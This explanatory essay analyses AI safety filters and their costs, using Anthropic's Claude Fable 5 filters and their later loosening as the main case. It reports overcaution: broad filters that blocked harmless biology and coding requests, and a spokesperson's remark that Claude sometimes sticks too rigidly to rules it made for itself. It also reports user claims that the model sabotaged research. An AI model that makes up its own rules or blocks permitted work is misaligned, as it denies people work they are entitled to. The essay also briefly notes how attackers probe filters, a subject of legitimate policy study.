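Let *q* be the yearly chance of a catastrophe without the filter, *r* the share of that chance that the filter removes, and *H* the harm the catastrophe would do. Let *B* be the number of harmless requests the filter blocks in a year and *c* the average cost of a block. On average, the filter does more good than harm if

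*q* × *r* × *H* > *B* × *c*.

In an invented example, a broad biology filter sends 20 million harmless requests a year to a weaker model. Each redirection wastes about five minutes of the user's time, worth $2.50, for a total of $50 million a year. The filter is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill 10,000 people. The company values each life at $10 million, so the loss would be $100 billion. The broad filter halves the chance of this catastrophe. A narrower filter redirects 85% fewer harmless requests, which lowers the annual cost to $7.5 million, but it reduces the chance of catastrophe by only 45%. The table adds the remaining expected harm to the cost of redirecting harmless requests.

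| Assumed yearly chance of catastrophe | No filter | Narrow filter | Broad filter | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1,000 million | $557.5 million | $550 million | Broad |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $62.5 million | $100 million | Narrow |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $13 million | $55 million | None |

The narrow filter is best if the chance lies between about 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 120. Nobody can estimate the chance precisely enough to rule out the other two options, so sensible people with the same data could make opposite decisions. The company should write down the chance it assumed so that critics can dispute that number instead of guessing at its motives.

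A year without an attack would be almost no evidence that the broad filter works, so waiting won't settle the matter. If the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 100 without a filter, the probability of a year with no attack is 99%, and the broad filter raises it only to 99.5%.

The company can, however, test how much protection it would lose by narrowing the filter. If the narrow filter removed 49% of the chance instead of 45%, the broad one would be worth its extra cost only if the yearly chance exceeded about 1 in 24. If the narrow filter removed 30%, the broad one would be better above about 1 in 470. Testing the filters with dangerous requests can't measure these percentages directly, but it can show whether the narrow filter catches nearly as much as the broad one or far less.

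The calculation also doesn't account for people who would give up much more than the expected loss to avoid an irreversible disaster. And an average loss of five minutes could hide a severe case, such as a researcher whose treatment reaches patients a year late. The company should therefore set separate limits for severe side effects instead of converting them into minutes and adding them to the total.

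### Rules for the decision

The company can agree in advance what it will do with each kind of result.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The policy reduces its target harm, and every side effect is within its limit | Keep it and set the next review date |
| It reduces the target harm, but a side effect exceeds its limit for some topic or group | Narrow it there |
| It shows no sign of reducing the target harm, and people are paying for it | Reverse it |
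| The results are too uncertain | Extend it once, with a larger sample and an end date |
| It probably caused a severe injury | Pause it at once |

Evidence that a filter meant to prevent catastrophes "reduces the target harm" has to come from experts who try to get dangerous help from the model despite the filter. As with the medicine-dose rule, the company should have a narrower, tested replacement ready before it pauses the filter, or send the affected topics to a weaker model until it has fixed the problem.

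A company that loosens a filter should run a new safety check, because the benefits appear within days but any missed harm may never appear in the logs. It can keep the old filter running without letting it block anything, and review the requests that only the old filter would have blocked. If reviewers read 3,000 of these and find nothing dangerous, the true share of dangerous requests among them is probably below 1 in 1,000 (the upper 95% limit is about 3 divided by the sample size). This is good evidence against common misuse, but weak evidence against one weapon maker among millions of users. The company should therefore also pay outside experts to attack the new filter with prompts its developers haven't seen, and repeat the exercise some weeks later, when real attackers have had time to learn what the filter allows. It should decide beforehand what miss rate would make it tighten the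 filter again.

### How Claude Fable 5 started

Anthropic's handling of Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented recent case of a company narrowing a broad policy. Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a rival. Flagged requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Anthropic said the filters were deliberately cautious and triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

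That average did not reflect the experience of people who worked in biology, because Fable 5 handed over most requests on the subject. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, though the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards. In *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026), a genomics researcher describes asking Fable 5 to plan how to translate a program from one programming language to another. The system immediately flagged the request, presumably because the program analyses RNA. Earlier Claude models had helped with similar translations, and the researcher eventually completed this one.

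Such blocks are false positives, as Anthropic calls them, because the requests were harmless. But many weren't over-refusals, because Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the reasoning using the cybersecurity filter. The company sets the filter to also block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Fewer dangerous requests then get through, and a trick that gets slightly past the filter usually reaches only harmless material. A better classifier can make a smaller margin possible, but the company still has to decide to reduce it.

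### Hidden and visible limits

Anthropic treated requests for help with building frontier language models differently. Fable 5 still answered them, but Anthropic weakened the answers without notifying users, for instance by changing the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), the only disclosure was a passage in the 319-page system card. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but if developers doing this work sent 1% of all traffic, that would be 3% of their requests.

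Protests began within hours. A day after the launch, Anthropic agreed to make the limit visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8.

Users can only report mistakes they notice. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that a hidden limit ends these reports and removes much of the company's incentive and ability to make the filter more precise. The limit could also spread to other subjects without outsiders being able to tell. The company still has its logs, but as with any filter, they often don't show whether a flagged user was innocent. It could ask the users, but then it would have to reveal the limit.

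The best argument for secrecy is that a warning helps attackers, who can keep rewording a request until the warning disappears. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that visible safeguards have to withstand such probing, whereas hidden ones can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Anthropic therefore warned that users might see more mistaken flags once the safeguards were visible. Soon afterwards, a commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reported being downgraded to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8 did the work so well that the commenter noticed the switch only because of the notice. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that people could easily miss a hidden limit.

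Secrecy also makes later complaints less reliable. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in November 2026 users accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning research. One developer built a tool to pass such work to rival models. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company weakens answers about AI research when serving them, and suggested that Claude sometimes sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during long tasks. That may well be true, but people who remember June have a reason to suspect that an ordinary mistake was intentional. The company then has to separate those suspicions from reports of real side effects.

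The spokesperson also said Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. No filter flags a request affected by this kind of limit, so the limit can't trigger a notice and the company has to announce it beforehand.

Visible limits seem the better default, even if they produce more false positives. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* strongly criticizes the hidden limit but accepts that Anthropic was within its rights, and consistent, in using visible filters. A company worried about probing can tell users that it has weakened or rerouted an answer without telling them which words triggered the filter.

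### Withdrawal, return and loosening

The US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same things. It still trained a stricter filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By the company's own account, the filter prevented little additional harm, although it may have helped to bring the model back.

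In August Anthropic loosened the biology filter. It rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. Everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology would now mostly get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to the weaker model.

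Anthropic expected total fallbacks to fall much more on some products than on others. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% on each product and nothing else changed, dividing the percentage fall in the total by 85% gives the share of fallbacks that biology had caused. On Claude.ai, for example, the expected fall of 67% implies a share of 67 / 85, or about 79%.

| Product | Expected fall in all fallbacks | Implied share caused by biology before the change |
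|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, the chat website | 67% | 79% |
| Cowork, for office tasks | 55% | 65% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% |
| Developer platform | 7% | 8% |

Most people who used the chat website would have noticed the difference, but most programmers would not. A company that reported only the 85% figure would be truthful, but programmers would expect far too much.

It is unclear which fallbacks the 85% figure covers. In August Anthropic applied it to all biology-related fallbacks. A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two claims agree only under certain conditions. If research questions had caused 30 of every 100 biology fallbacks and the filter still blocked all of them, an 85% fall in the other 70 would leave about 40 fallbacks, a total fall of about 60%. If the filter still blocked every research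 question, the total could fall by 85% only if those questions had caused at most 15 of the 100.

Fable 5.1, released in September, brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because the model was now allowed to search for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code to exploit them. In the same announcement, Anthropic described the change as 60% fewer false positives, but it had blocked vulnerability searches on purpose, so those blocks were not false positives. If vulnerability searches had caused 30 of every 100 interventions and all of them were now allowed, the other interventions would have fallen from 70 to 40, or by 43%. That figure would better measure whether the filter had become more accurate.

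### Why the months don't compare

Fable 5's side effects are hard to track from June to September because conditions changed several times. The original filters ran for only three days before the withdrawal, when many users were presumably testing the new model's limits. The cybersecurity filter became stricter in July, and Anthropic measured September's improvement against "the previous safeguards", presumably the stricter ones. If interventions had risen from 100 at launch to 150 in July, a 60% fall would bring them to 60, only 40% below the launch level.

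By August, each fallback probably also hurt users less than in June, because flagged biology questions went to Opus 5 instead of the older Opus 4.8. Independent tests give a rough idea of what users lose. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a set of agent tasks in which Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% for tasks that the filters diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the gap doesn't measure the loss reliably. A company could measure the loss directly by running both models on the same harmless requests.

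The announcements also use different measures: the share of sessions with a fallback in June, the drop in fallbacks in August, and interventions per session in September. One long session can contain many fallbacks, so readers can't convert one figure into another.

### Did the looser filters miss more harm?

The August announcement states that the new biology classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and research content, but gives no rate. The September announcement reports that Anthropic's own tests, two outside organisations and an automated attack found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of the cybersecurity filters. These results are useful, but a filter that resists every severe attack can still miss more of the ordinary dangerous requests than its predecessor did.

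Anthropic had been somewhat more specific in June. An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Repeating that test in September and publishing both results would have shown directly whether loosening the filter had made Fable 5 more likely to comply with such requests.

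A company can publish miss rates without describing how to evade its filter. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this for a tool that asks Claude to assess each conversation after it has replied. On Fable 5, at a 1% false positive rate, the tool caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as possibly harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures leave out dangerous conversations that both systems missed, so they aren't true catch rates. Even so, readers would have learned much more from the same figures for the old and new biology filters than from the word "generally".

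### Was it right to start broad?

Anthropic argues that it had to choose between broad filters and a delay of weeks or months. With broad filters, most people got a better model at once, and biologists still got answers from a capable older one. If a filter blocks too much, the company can also stop most of the damage by loosening it, but nobody can recall a pathogen. This argument is strong if the yearly chance of catastrophe is close to the figure in the top row of the invented table.

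The case against starting broad is that the burden fell on a small group, biologists and security engineers, who had some of the most valuable uses for the model and got the least from it. Constantin reports that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task, which disrupts work more than one weaker answer does. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models also told Axios, in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This account is second-hand, and the founder's business benefits when customers use several models, but it is what one would expect.

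Broad filters also interfered with outside testing. Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when one tester counted its refusals as failures. Anthropic chose the launch date itself, so it was partly responsible for the need to hurry.

On balance, starting with a broad policy is defensible for harms that could be catastrophic, provided the company treats the breadth as temporary. In *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Anthropic told Axios that fallbacks on harmless requests should decline over time, and it loosened the biology filter about two months after the launch. But it could also have named a date by which basic biology questions would get through, and used the weeks before launch to run the filter silently on biology questions that people had sent to older models. That test would easily have found that the filter caught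 "What is protein?"

### Letting verified professionals through

Some requests are dangerous from one person and valuable from another, and no classifier can tell which is which from the text alone, so a company can check who is asking. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program for research organisations. Members get models with looser filters in their field, while the other safeguards stay on. OpenAI has a comparable scheme for biology, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

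This is probably the best remedy for professional work, but it helps slowly and unevenly. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic promised some researchers biology access within weeks, but Axios reported that the wider programme had no clear timeline. By September the first life scientists had joined, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. OpenAI considers only institutions that have a service agreement with it, and reviews their governance and biosafety controls. A university hospital can meet such conditions more easily than a graduate student, a freelance security tester or a small laboratory in Kenya. Membership also doesn't always cover the newest model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* notes that the cybersecurity programme doesn't include Opus 5.5.

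Verifying users also creates security and privacy risks. Applicants have to give the company information about themselves and their work, and verified accounts are a target for theft because they unlock the capabilities that the filter restricts. The company also gains influence over who can do research with the best tools, including research that competes with its own.

Verification can also distort the monitoring. If a filter wrongly blocks 1,000 researchers a week and 600 of them get verified access, wrong blocks will fall by 60%, even though the filter still blocks the other 400. The company should report the rate of wrong blocks for unverified users separately, along with how many people applied for verification, how many it accepted, how long applicants waited, and how these results differed by country and size of organisation.

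Privacy protections can also reduce what the company sees. In June, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find false positives. In September, it announced a system that lets business customers keep the data in their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves. This improves confidentiality, but Anthropic may then learn about mistaken blocks only if those customers report them.

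### What the law asks companies to report

Incident-reporting laws mostly cover harm that an AI system causes, and rarely cover help that it wrongly withholds. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including those that directly or indirectly lead to death, serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A needless refusal might qualify if someone died because of it, as might systematic discrimination in refusals, but a refusal that only wasted an engineer's afternoon would not. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor how those systems perform after release, which could include tracking wrong refusals, but general chatbots don't usually count as high-risk.

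California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, is narrower. Its "critical safety incidents" include stolen model weights, loss of control and catastrophic harm, but not wrongly blocked use. SB 243, the state's law on companion chatbots, is more relevant because it requires operators to report annually from July 2027 how many times they referred users to crisis services. But an operator could comply without checking how many of those users were in crisis, and a regulator couldn't tell whether a rise in the total meant better detection or more false alarms.

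The EU's Digital Services Act is a more useful model. It requires many online services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated content moderation. Lawmakers wrote it mainly for user posts, and it is unclear how far it covers a chatbot's refusals, but it is a precedent for requiring companies to report mistaken blocking to the public.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that the threshold for reporting should depend on the rule's purpose. By that reasoning, regulators shouldn't ask for an incident report on every wrong refusal, because millions of small complaints could make the few serious ones hard to find. Regularly publishing error rates would suit common, mild harms better, with individual reports only when a refusal probably contributed to serious injury.

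### What a public report should contain

Companies don't need to wait for such a law. They could write a short report after each major safety policy change. The table below lists what the report could cover and compares each item with Anthropic's announcement of the August biology update.

| Item | What Anthropic published in August | What a fuller report would add |
|---|---|---|
| The change | Rewritten rules, a retrained classifier and the topics it still blocks | The exact rules for borderline cases, and the versions compared |
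| Wrong blocks | An 85% fall in biology fallbacks in testing | The share of allowed biology requests blocked before and after, by product and language |
| Users affected | Examples of questions that should now get through | The share of users who are blocked repeatedly |
| Missed harm | A statement that the filter still generally triggers | Miss rates for both filters on the same dangerous requests |
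| Outside checking | Experts gave feedback on the rules | An independent test of the finished filter |
| Next steps | More refinement and verified access | A review date, and the results that would lead Anthropic to loosen or tighten the filter |

The report should also state the limits the company set before launch, say whether the results met them, and describe any serious injury the policy may have contributed to. It should give uncertainty ranges and correct its expected figures once live data are available. The August percentages came from tests, so users will want to know whether the live results match them.

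Some of this could help attackers. A company might reasonably withhold the weak points of its biology filter, publish miss rates only as a range, and describe flaws only after fixing them. It can give the full results to a government tester such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which examined both the old and the new cybersecurity filters for Fable 5 in June. Secrecy is much harder to justify for wrong blocks, because outsiders can already find many of them with systems such as AI Watchman. They can't discover how many people the blocks affect, and that number would be of little use to a weapon maker.
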